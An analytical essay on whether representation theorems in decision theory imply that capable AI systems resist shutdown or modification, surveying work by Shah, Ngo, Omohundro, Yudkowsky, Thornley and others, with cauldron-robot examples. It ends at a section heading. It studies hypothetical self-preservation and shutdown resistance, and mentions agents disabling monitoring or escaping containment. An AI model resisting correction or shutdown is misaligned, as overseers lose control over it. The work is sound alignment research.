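# Do representation theorems over trajectories imply utility maximisers that resist modification?

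## What the theorems say and what is claimed to follow from them

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1947. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that economists rely on such theorems when they infer what people value from what they choose, a method called revealed preference.

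Some AI safety researchers argue that very capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms and so, by the theorems, will behave like utility maximisers. They conclude that these systems will resist anyone who tries to switch them off or change their goals. Much of the dispute about this argument concerns what counts as an outcome. The axioms allow an outcome to be either a snapshot of the world at one moment or a trajectory, meaning the whole course of events from start to finish.

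### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example of a robot that fills a cauldron with water to explain the subject in a 2016 talk. MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of the talk. With some invented numbers, the robot can serve as a worked example.

Suppose the job can end in three ways: the cauldron is full, half full or empty. These are the outcomes, and exactly one of them will occur. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the robot runs with its bucket, it has a 70% chance of a full cauldron and a 30% chance of spilling everything. If it walks, it runs out of time and the cauldron is certain to be half full. Let the utilities be 1 for full, 0.6 for half full and 0 for empty. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by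 its probability:

- running: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- walking: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

An agent that maximises expected utility with these numbers runs. If a half-full cauldron had utility 0.8, it would walk.

The figure 0.6 means only that the agent is indifferent between a half-full cauldron for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a full one and a 40% chance of an empty one. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding five gives the two options scores of 12 and 11, so the robot still runs. Similarly, preferring one lottery to another in this theory just means being disposed to choose it, whatever the agent is made of and whether or not it feels anything.

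### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write L ≽ M when an agent either prefers lottery L to lottery M or is indifferent between them. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. There are no cycles of preference.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. In the cauldron example, p was 0.6.
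- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when a gamble between L and any third lottery N is at least as good as a gamble between M and N at the same odds. As LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* glosses it, swapping a better component into a gamble cannot make the gamble worse.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states the result for a finite set of outcomes Ω. If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u from Ω to the real numbers such that

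L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique up to replacing u by au + b with a > 0, which is why multiplying by ten and adding five changed nothing.

Independence is the least obvious of the four, and people often violate it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) adapts a famous experiment, the Allais paradox. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same inequality reversed. No utility function fits both preferences. The second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a fair coin lands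 heads, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reads the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. If an agent faces N possible outcomes and no uncertainty, a full list of its choices has one entry for each pair of outcomes. That is N(N − 1)/2 entries, or 499,500 for a thousand outcomes. If the choices are transitive, a single ranking of the thousand outcomes replaces the list. With lotteries, there are infinitely many pairs to compare and no list could cover them, but under the four axioms a thousand numbers are enough to work out what the agent would choose between any two lotteries.

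On this reading, the theorem allows a utility function to give any value to any outcome, independently of the values it gives to the rest. Conditions such as "more money is always better" are assumptions that people add to the theorem. Yudkowsky agrees on this point, and states in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that coherence does not determine which things to value or how much.

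### Fitted and explicit maximisers

The theorem concerns an agent's choices, which almost any mechanism could produce. Suppose a cauldron robot's program has a single rule, to run if the chance of a full cauldron is above 60% and otherwise walk. The program contains no utilities and never computes an expectation, but the robot chooses between running and walking exactly as an agent with utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 would. The robot is a *fitted maximiser*, meaning that an observer can describe its behaviour as maximising a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. An *explicit maximiser* contains a utility function and chooses actions by computing with it. For example, a program might store the three utilities, compute expected utilities of 0.7 for running and 0.6 for walking, and pick the action with the larger one.

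Yudkowsky makes the same distinction using the example of a hospital administrator called Robert, who spends a fixed budget so as to save as many lives as possible. Robert must then spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't prove Robert has such a number in his head, and Robert may find it taboo to think of a price at all. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between, his choices are consistent with a price of $510,000 and also with one of $590,000.

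The two prices do imply different choices about a future option at $550,000 per life. This can happen because a partial fit reproduces only the behaviour seen so far and extrapolates the rest. A full fit reproduces the agent's whole *policy*, the rule for what it does after every possible history, including histories that never happen.

A reward function, the score engineers use to train an AI system by reinforcement learning, is also different from a utility function. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not end up with that reward as its effective utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

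### Snapshots, observations and actions

Each example so far has used whatever definition of an outcome suited it, but the definition needs more care when an agent acts repeatedly. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, points out that the theorem is about preferences at a single time, over mostly hypothetical lotteries, while arguments about AI are about agents' observable behaviour over time. Applying the theorem to that behaviour requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

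Ngo describes a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If outcomes are places to be, and staying put was always an option, the traveller has circular preferences and has wasted $150, but if outcomes are whole trajectories, the traveller likes round trips. Some ordinary human goals make sense only if outcomes are trajectories. Ngo mentions an author who hopes that at least one person will read a certain book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

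Three domains for the utility function matter in this debate, and the cauldron robot can separate them. Let it work for four minutes. In each minute it either pours or stands still, and its camera records only whether the cauldron is full or empty at the end of that minute. Three possible runs are:

| Run | Water level, minute by minute | What the robot does | Points per full minute | Point if the level never falls | Point if the robot never pours |
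| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | empty, empty, full, full | pours in minute three | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spill | empty, full, empty, full | pours, knocks the cauldron over, pours again | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | empty, empty, full, full | stands still while a person pours | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A *state-based utility* depends only on snapshots of the world, here the water level. One example awards a point for each full minute. Every run in the table has two full minutes and two empty ones, so any utility that adds up fixed values for "full" and "empty" must score all three runs equally. An *observation-history utility* depends on the full sequence of the agent's observations and ignores its actions. It can score Spill lower because the recorded level fell, but it must give Steady and Helped the same score. An *action-observation-history utility* depends on the full sequence of actions and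 observations. It can give all three runs different scores, and it can reward an action for its own sake.

The person could also have a suspend button. Pressing it stops the robot for the rest of the run and turns on a light in the camera's view. A utility over actions and observations can award its point for standing still whenever the light is on. Under a utility that counts only full minutes, the button matters only through its effect on the water.

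These boundaries depend on how much a state includes. If it includes a perfect log of everything the robot has done, a utility function over states can reward anything that a utility function over histories can. Ngo notes that real situations never repeat exactly, since at least the agent's memories differ.

Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories, because the policy and the chances in the environment together determine each trajectory's probability. The theorem therefore applies to trajectories unchanged, and Levine offers the set of trajectories as an example of Ω. But the compact description becomes much longer, because it needs one number for each trajectory. With two possible actions and two possible observations each minute, a four-minute run has 4⁴ = 256 possible action-observation histories, and a one-hour run has about 10³⁶. Listing a number for each is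 still far shorter than listing choices between all possible lotteries, but nobody could write it out.

### From the axioms to resistance

The inference from the theorem to resistance has four steps:

1. Sufficiently capable agents satisfy the axioms, or come close enough that humans cannot catch them in a violation.
2. An agent that satisfies the axioms maximises the expectation of some utility function.
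3. An agent that maximises a utility function protects that function from change, and protects itself from shutdown.
4. So sufficiently capable agents resist modification.

The steps of the argument come from Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who reach premise 1 in different ways. Nobody published the argument in quite these words.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) assumes goals from the outset, defining an artificial intelligence as having "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro then introduces the expected utility theorem. An agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or it can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing it values. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a system that can rewrite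 itself has reason to remove all the weaknesses it can find, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

Omohundro next argues that fitted maximisers become explicit ones. A system's first goals may be implicit in an algorithm, but a system that expects to modify itself again has reason to write its goals out clearly as a stored utility function, so that later versions serve them too. On this account, Premise 3 follows because a changed function would direct all future behaviour towards something else, and because a chess robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off. Omohundro allows three exceptions, which he regards as odd cases: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, a function so large that deleting unused parts saves worthwhile space, and a deliberate change that makes a threat of retaliation credible.

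Yudkowsky begins with self-defeating behaviour, in which an agent follows a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another would have done strictly better, as when an agent pays to end up back where it started. In the 2017 essay, he relies on a family of results and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, rather than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as the real argument for expected utility. In the talk, he concludes that an agent advanced enough to have lost most self-defeating behaviour will act *as if* it had consistent utilities, which is a claim about fitted maximisers. But he also introduces the subject of the talk as machines that make good decisions "in the service of whatever goals they may have been programmed with", so he assumes there too that the machines have goals. For premise 3, the MIRI transcript gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that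 would turn him into a murderer because he does not want murders to happen.

The argument is valid only if "maximises" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is about a fitted maximiser, with a utility function over whichever outcomes the axioms covered. Omohundro's version of premise 3 is about a system with a stored utility function and a goal in the world. It also matters whether goals are a conclusion of the argument or an assumption.

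The evidence on premise 1 is about what happens to agents that violate the axioms, through money pumps (sequences of trades that drain such an agent's resources) and the pressures of competition and training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that alignment researchers have traditionally taken this premise for granted, but the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem supports it. The challenge to premise 2 comes from proofs that construct a utility function over trajectories for any behaviour. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), sets out the objection that people draw from those proofs: if every observable sequence of behaviour fits some utility function, then an observer who learns that an agent maximises one learns nothing about what it will do.

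Mathematical models in which an agent can accept or block a change to its own goals address premise 3. Counting theorems also bear on it, because they compare how many utility functions favour survival with how many do not. Complexity measures are relevant too if only simple utility functions count. Researchers can test the conclusion more directly by fitting goals to the observed behaviour of an actual system and checking whether those goals predict what it does next.

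## Proofs that any behaviour maximises some utility function over trajectories

If utility may depend on whole trajectories, including the agent's own actions, then premise 2 of the argument holds for every agent. The proof is to define a utility function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it would do in every situation. In 2018, Rohin Shah published the version that most later discussion refers to. As first stated, it fails for an agent that lets people switch it off, and the correction is important to the question of self-preservation.

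### Shah's construction

Take an agent's full policy π, which specifies an action after every possible history h. Shah assigns a utility to each step:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its steps. An agent that follows the policy π gets 1 at every step, and one that departs from π gets a lower total, so π maximises utility. This utility function is defined over action-observation histories and contains a full copy of π, which is a problem if only simple utility functions count.

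Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise the expectation of some utility function. There is no obvious way to exploit either, since it's hard to say what they would count as a loss. But neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of bringing about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. Shah concludes that saying an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour, and that any argument for dangerous goals needs a further premise about what kind of utility function an AI system will have.

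The idea had appeared shortly before in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems with rewards that a model learns from human feedback. The paper uses it to reassure readers that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent avoids a list of failures, such as disabling its monitoring systems or breaking out of containment. If H is not empty, designers could in theory reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and an optimal agent would then stay within H. The paper adds that a reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function or need too much data to learn it.

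### Shutdown at step two

Suppose the cauldron robot can work for up to ten steps, and a person can ask it to shut down once, at step 2. The robot's policy is to keep working unless someone asks it to shut down, and to shut down if asked. Shutting down ends the episode.

Under Shah's function, the robot gets 1 for working at step 1 and 1 for complying at step 2, a total of 2. If it instead refuses at step 2 and then goes back to following the policy, it gets nothing for step 2 but 1 for step 1 and 1 for each of steps 3 to 10, a total of 9. The function was meant to describe a compliant robot, but resisting gets the highest score. Anyone who used the function to predict the robot's behaviour would wrongly expect it to resist.

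The problem remains with discounting. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the work would otherwise go on forever. Complying is then worth 1 + γ and refusing once is worth 1 + γ²/(1 − γ), so refusing is worth more whenever γ is above ½.

A commenter on Shah's argument, who co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, noticed the gap and proposed keeping utility at 0 for every step after the agent first departs from π. Refusing at step 2 then scores 1, and complying still scores 2. The reward based on H already works this way if no continuation of a bad history counts as good. Shah accepted the point and replied that the original version assumed an infinite horizon with no terminal states. The nearest equivalent in a ten-step episode is to keep counting after shutdown, with a point for each step the robot is switched off.

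| Rule for awarding utility | Complies at step 2 | Refuses once, then follows the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for each matching step, until the episode ends | 2 | 9 |
| The same, but 0 from the first mismatch onwards | 2 | 1 |
| 1 for each matching step, including steps spent switched off | 10 | 9 |
| −1 for each mismatch and 0 for each match | 0 | −1 |

The rule in the last row adapts a reward that *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses in a proof about a related question. It has an advantage over the proposed repair, which gives 0 whatever happens after the robot refuses and so doesn't determine what the robot would do from then on. The rule's penalty continues to apply after a mismatch, so the rule determines π's action after every history, including histories that the robot would never bring about, and therefore gives a full fit in the strict sense.

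The same construction works for a robot whose policy is to refuse every request. Under the repaired function for that policy, refusing at step 2 and working to the end scores 10, while shutting down scores 1. The compliant robot and the resisting one are therefore both fitted maximisers, and both satisfy the axioms over trajectories. Since the compliant robot lets people switch it off, the axioms alone cannot imply that an agent will resist shutdown.

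A utility function can also be fitted to behaviour that includes a change of goal. Suppose that at step 2 the person reprograms the robot to empty cauldrons, and the robot holds still for this and then empties cauldrons for eight steps. The policy covers all ten steps, so the fitted function gives one point for filling at step 1, one for holding still at step 2 and one for emptying at each later step. This function stays the same throughout, although anyone watching would think the robot's goal had changed. In this sense every agent keeps its utility function, including one that lets people rewrite its program.

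Shah's unrepaired function shows one way self-preservation can arise. If the total grows with every step in operation, an agent that maximises it has a reason to stay in operation, whatever it does at each step. One commenter said that if the twitching robot were maximising how much it twitched, it might gain control of resources to avoid breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent with that aim would be a threat. But the robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, its behaviour fits a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment. Both utility functions fit all the twitching so far, but only the one that rewards more twitching implies that the robot will defend itself.

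The reward based on H can also favour staying in operation. If H permits several courses of action, the longer ones earn more reward, so an agent might choose a permitted course that makes a shutdown request less likely. Shah's construction, once repaired, avoids this because it permits only one action after each history.

### Coherence over states and over trajectories

In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky predicts that powerful agents will appear coherent, so it matters what an incoherent agent would look like. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives two definitions of coherence.

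Under Definition 1, outcomes are states of the world at an instant. An agent's behaviour is coherent if there is some utility function over states for which it has always chosen the best available action. The value V of a state is a fixed amount for the state itself plus the expected value of the best course of action from that state. Under Definition 2, outcomes are complete trajectories of the world, and behaviour is coherent if the agent's choices maximise some utility function over trajectories.

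Ngo tests the definitions on the traveller who pays for a round trip from San Francisco. Suppose the states are just the three cities, and the traveller could have stayed put each time. Paying to leave San Francisco for San Jose implies that V(San Jose) > V(San Francisco). The next two legs imply that V(Berkeley) > V(San Jose) and V(San Francisco) > V(Berkeley). These inequalities contradict each other, so the trip is incoherent under Definition 1. It is coherent under Definition 2, because the traveller maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the trajectory with this round trip and 0 to every other trajectory. The same construction works for any series of observed choices, so Definition 2 never counts an agent as incoherent.

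Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have been thinking of preferences over trajectories. But no coherence theorem requires utility to be about states, and Ngo thinks preferences over trajectories describe people better. Besides the author who hopes for a thousand years of readers, he mentions people who care about following rules or acting virtuously, and so care about how events unfold as well as how they end.

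In a revised version of the essay, Ngo adds that Definition 1 excludes less than it seems to. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything, because every option is equally good. An agent with imperfect information acts on its beliefs, and for any limited record of behaviour, some strange prior beliefs would justify it. An observer could rule out widespread indifference and unreasonable beliefs, but this takes a judgement about what is reasonable, which the theorem doesn't supply.

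Ngo also notes that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, but he expects very capable agents to want to keep theirs. If an agent could shape the world perfectly to suit its utility function, no change to that function could improve the outcome by its present standards, and many changes would make it worse. This reasoning is plausible when utility depends on how the world turns out. It fails for the robot that holds still during reprogramming, because the utility function fitted to its behaviour assigns more utility to allowing the change.

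Ngo later added a note at the top of the essay saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by its broad thrust. This doubt affects Definition 1 as an account of what Yudkowsky meant, but not the result about trajectories, which depends only on Shah's construction. Ngo suggests that we stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

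### Finely individuated outcomes

Philosophers discussed the same difficulty long before this debate. James Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, treats it as a problem about how finely to individuate outcomes, meaning how much detail to use in telling them apart.

Suppose a woman chooses X when the alternative is Y, Y when the alternative is Z, and Z when the alternative is X. With three outcomes, her preferences go in a circle. But she might care about what she turned down. Then "X when she could have had Y" is a different outcome from "X when she could have had Z", and her three choices involve six outcomes:

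- X, having been able to have Y, over Y, having been able to have X
- Y, having been able to have Z, over Z, having been able to have Y
- Z, having been able to have X, over X, having been able to have Z

No outcome appears twice, so there is no circle, and any ranking that respects these three comparisons is transitive. To find a circle, an observer would have to know how she compares outcomes from different lines, such as X when she could have had Y and Y when she could have had Z. Nobody can offer her that choice, because whichever she took, the alternative would not be the one specified in the outcome's description. Dreier calls such a preference impractical and points out that no behaviour could reveal it. Ngo observes that situations never repeat exactly, which would also break the circle.

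Fine individuation helps to defend reasonable people whose choices only look inconsistent, but Dreier warns that it threatens to trivialise the axioms. He suggests asking the woman whether she really was distinguishing the outcomes so finely. If she says she wasn't, her preferences are inconsistent after all. This seems sensible for people, but it concedes the main point, that her choices alone can't show her preferences to be inconsistent.

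Dreier also thinks it misleading to read decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility, because anyone who obeys the axioms already does so and anyone who violates them has no utility function to maximise. On Dreier's view, the useful advice is to attend to the axioms. This fits Shah's reading of a utility function as a compact description of choices.

### Behaviour as the unique solution to a problem

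Some trivial fits are compatible with too many behaviours. A constant utility function, for example, ranks all policies equally, so it fits every policy and gives no predictions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask the stricter question of when a behaviour is the *only* best way to achieve some goal. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

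One proof describes a system purely by its policy and pairs it with an imagined environment. At each step, the environment sends the system an observation and may also produce a success signal that the system cannot see. The goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. A policy is uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random.

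The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs an environment for the given policy. While the system follows the policy, the environment sends a random observation at each step and produces success with probability ¾. Once the system departs from the policy, success can no longer occur. A system that always follows the policy succeeds with probability 1, because the chance of n failures in a row is (¼)ⁿ.

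For example, suppose a robot can observe only whether a light is on or off, and its policy is to work until the light comes on and then stay off for good. A second robot does the same, except that it ignores a light that comes on at the first step. The second robot fails only if the light comes on at that step, which has probability ½, and neither of the first two steps brings success, which has probability 1/16. It therefore succeeds with probability 31/32, while the compliant first robot succeeds with probability 1. In an environment built for the second robot, the second robot would be more likely to succeed than the first.

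The repair to Shah's construction uses the same penalty for leaving the policy. Randomising policies fail the test because each is a mixture of other policies, at least one of which does as well as the mixture. They can still be optimal, for instance if success is equally likely whatever the system does, but they are never the only optimum.

The result changes when the system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the unique best policy without memory. Whether a behaviour can be the unique solution to a problem therefore depends on what else the system could have done.

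McGregor and colleagues compare their result with the classical representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the observer already knows the agent's preferences, and they derive a utility function that is unique up to a change of scale. In McGregor and colleagues' result, the observer knows only the behaviour and has to attribute beliefs and a goal together. Many attributions can fit the same behaviour, and they can differ greatly. The imagined environment need not resemble the system's actual environment.

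This freedom also covers behaviour that seems to change direction. If a policy is optimal for one goal and set of beliefs, then after any series of events the rest of the policy is optimal for the same goal with updated beliefs. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and also assumes that success has not happened yet, because after success nothing the system does matters. An observer can therefore describe the reprogrammed cauldron robot as pursuing a single goal throughout and learning, at step 2, that emptying cauldrons is now the way to achieve it.

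McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it shows that every deterministic system is the perfect agent for some goal, which undercuts the hope of recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They also suspect that the attribution in the proof, which credits the system with believing that any departure from its actual behaviour means failure, would rarely if ever help to explain a real system. Their framework cannot rank this attribution below more natural ones, but they think that limits on memory and computation may eventually provide a way to do so.

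### Where the axioms still exclude something

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mostly concern lotteries. In a world without chance, they require only that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Shah also uses this to argue that the theorem is not the source of the danger. If a powerful AI system would be dangerous in an uncertain world, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world where it could predict everything exactly. But hardly anyone would argue that an AI system would cause a catastrophe just because its preferences are transitive.

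With lotteries, the axioms do exclude some preferences over trajectories. Let A and B be two complete trajectories, and suppose an agent could have A for certain, B for certain or a fair coin toss between them. If it strictly prefers the toss to both, no utility function represents its preferences, because the toss's expected utility, ½u(A) + ½u(B), cannot be greater than both u(A) and u(B). The preference violates independence, which implies that if A is at least as good as B, then A for certain is at least as good as the toss.

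Shah's construction doesn't help here, because A and B are fixed and neither includes the choice of a coin toss. In an actual choice, however, choosing the toss is an action and becomes part of the trajectory, so "A after choosing the toss" is a new outcome with its own utility. The violation exists only in hypothetical preferences, unless the observer has a reason to treat the two versions of A as the same. Shah has conceded that maximising expected utility is not an empty condition for someone who knows a system's counterfactual behaviour. He still holds that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk without assumptions about the structure of the world or the space of utility functions.

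Defining utility over a narrower domain makes some violations detectable. Suppose the cauldron robot can guarantee either a full cauldron or an empty one, but reliably chooses an action that gives a 50% chance of each, and its camera records only the water. A utility function over observation histories ignores the action itself, so the gamble's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of full and empty. Such a function can fit the choice only if the robot is indifferent between full and empty. A utility function over action-observation histories can fit it without that indifference, by assigning extra utility to the act of gambling.

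Researchers in reinforcement learning usually work with an even narrower domain. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study whether such rewards can express three types of task that a designer might want: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They exclude history-based rewards partly because the number of histories grows so fast with length that such rewards may be unreasonable to learn.

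Their main example resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state, and so on. In a simple case where the agent passes through both states once whatever it does, the value of a policy is just the sum of two rewards, so

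V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the other two must as well. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason, because a reward that makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some places and up in others.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the XOR example as a reason to consider several rewards at once. In the simple case, one reward could count uses of action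 1 and another uses of action 2, with each count required to be at least one.

These limits are mostly about sets of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. A single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state meets this condition, with one permitted action per state. For example, if the state includes the shutdown light, a compliant robot fits a reward of 0 for complying when the light is on and −1 for refusing. So restricting rewards to Markov ones does not imply resistance either.

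A utility function over states, which cannot reward actions, is more restrictive. Consider a robot that could switch itself off at any time but does so only when someone asks, and that returns to work with the same prospects as before if it refuses. It prefers working to being off when nobody asks, and the reverse when someone does. A utility function over states can fit both choices only if the robot is indifferent between the two. If the state records that the robot refused a request, working after a refusal is a different state and the conflict disappears. Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training would remove arbitrary preferences over histories, but that is a claim about how agents come to exist, not about what the axioms allow.

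## Exploitation and training as reasons to care about outcomes

A utility function over trajectories can fit any behaviour, so the argument for resistance must also assume that capable AI systems value outcomes, in the narrow sense of how the world turns out after they act, rather than the actions themselves. No representation theorem establishes this. Defenders of the assumption argue that traders can inflict losses on an inconsistent agent, and that training and competition favour some agents over others.

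### A money pump with prices

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay one cent to trade a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent has an apple again but has lost three cents, and a hundred rounds would cost it $3. This is a money pump, Yudkowsky's standard kind of example.

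Whether the agent has lost anything depends on what it values. Let its utility, in cents, be the value of the fruit and money it ends up with, plus s for every swap it makes. If an apple is worth v, refusing all three trades is worth v and a full round is worth v − 3 + 3s, so the round is a loss only if s is less than 1. The same three trades therefore leave an agent that cares only about its final holdings (s = 0) three cents worse off, and an agent that values each swap at two cents three cents better off.

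In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) removes the cycle from a similar round of trades by letting the agent's preferences depend on when each trade happens. Dreier removed a cycle in much the same way, by describing outcomes in finer detail.

Shah has turned the pump into a small theorem. Let A(w, w′) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world w to world w′, and suppose no tour that returns to its starting point extracts a positive total from the agent. Then if A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive, A(w₃, w₁) must be negative, because otherwise going from w₁ to w₂ to w₃ and back would be a pump. The fruit trader's customer violates this, since all three of its prices are one cent. The theorem is restricted to outcomes because it assumes that a price depends only on the present world and the proposed one. An agent whose price also depends on the date, or on how it reached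 the present world, has no such function A. Shah lists the lack of time-dependence among the theorem's assumptions.

The same applies to a cauldron-filling robot that values standing still whenever someone presses its suspend button. Anyone who reaches the button can stop the robot, so fewer cauldrons get filled. But the robot loses nothing by its own utility function, so the threat of money pumps gives it no reason to guard the button.

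### Thornley on completeness

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the case from exploitation fails regardless of what the agent values. AI safety researchers often cite theorems to claim that an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined these theorems and found none that supports the claim.

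Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in two similar results, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

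Completeness rules out *preferential gaps*, in which an agent neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. Thornley argues that an agent with such a gap can still choose, so having to choose doesn't require complete preferences. Slightly improving one option helps distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar.

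A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either swap, but it is now a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't force it to make both swaps. It could have followed a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then have kept the album, because it likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

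Thornley proves that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. If someone offers it the album or the egg, it may take either, but if it has just given up the egg and a dollar, it must take the album. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents its preferences. But once it has chosen an action for every history, Shah's construction fits a utility function over trajectories to its policy. So an agent can violate completeness over one set of outcomes, avoid the money pump, and still be a fitted maximiser over a more detailed set.

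Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in English will leave some out. He agreed that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, but thought this an odd test of whether "coherence theorems" exist. In his view, the objection to completeness repeats his earlier point that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all.

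Thornley answered that Shah's small theorem rules out only cycles of strict preference, while the main theorems require transitivity, which is a stronger condition. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms with money pumps in his 2022 book, but he assumes completeness when he argues for the other three. By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether other researchers had made a serious error.

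Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He treats preferences purely as a model of what a system would choose, and suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds on this view, though he doesn't develop the point. Even if he is right, an agent's complete preferences may be over trajectories. Gaps in preferences may also be useful to designers, since Thornley has proposed using them to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

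### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

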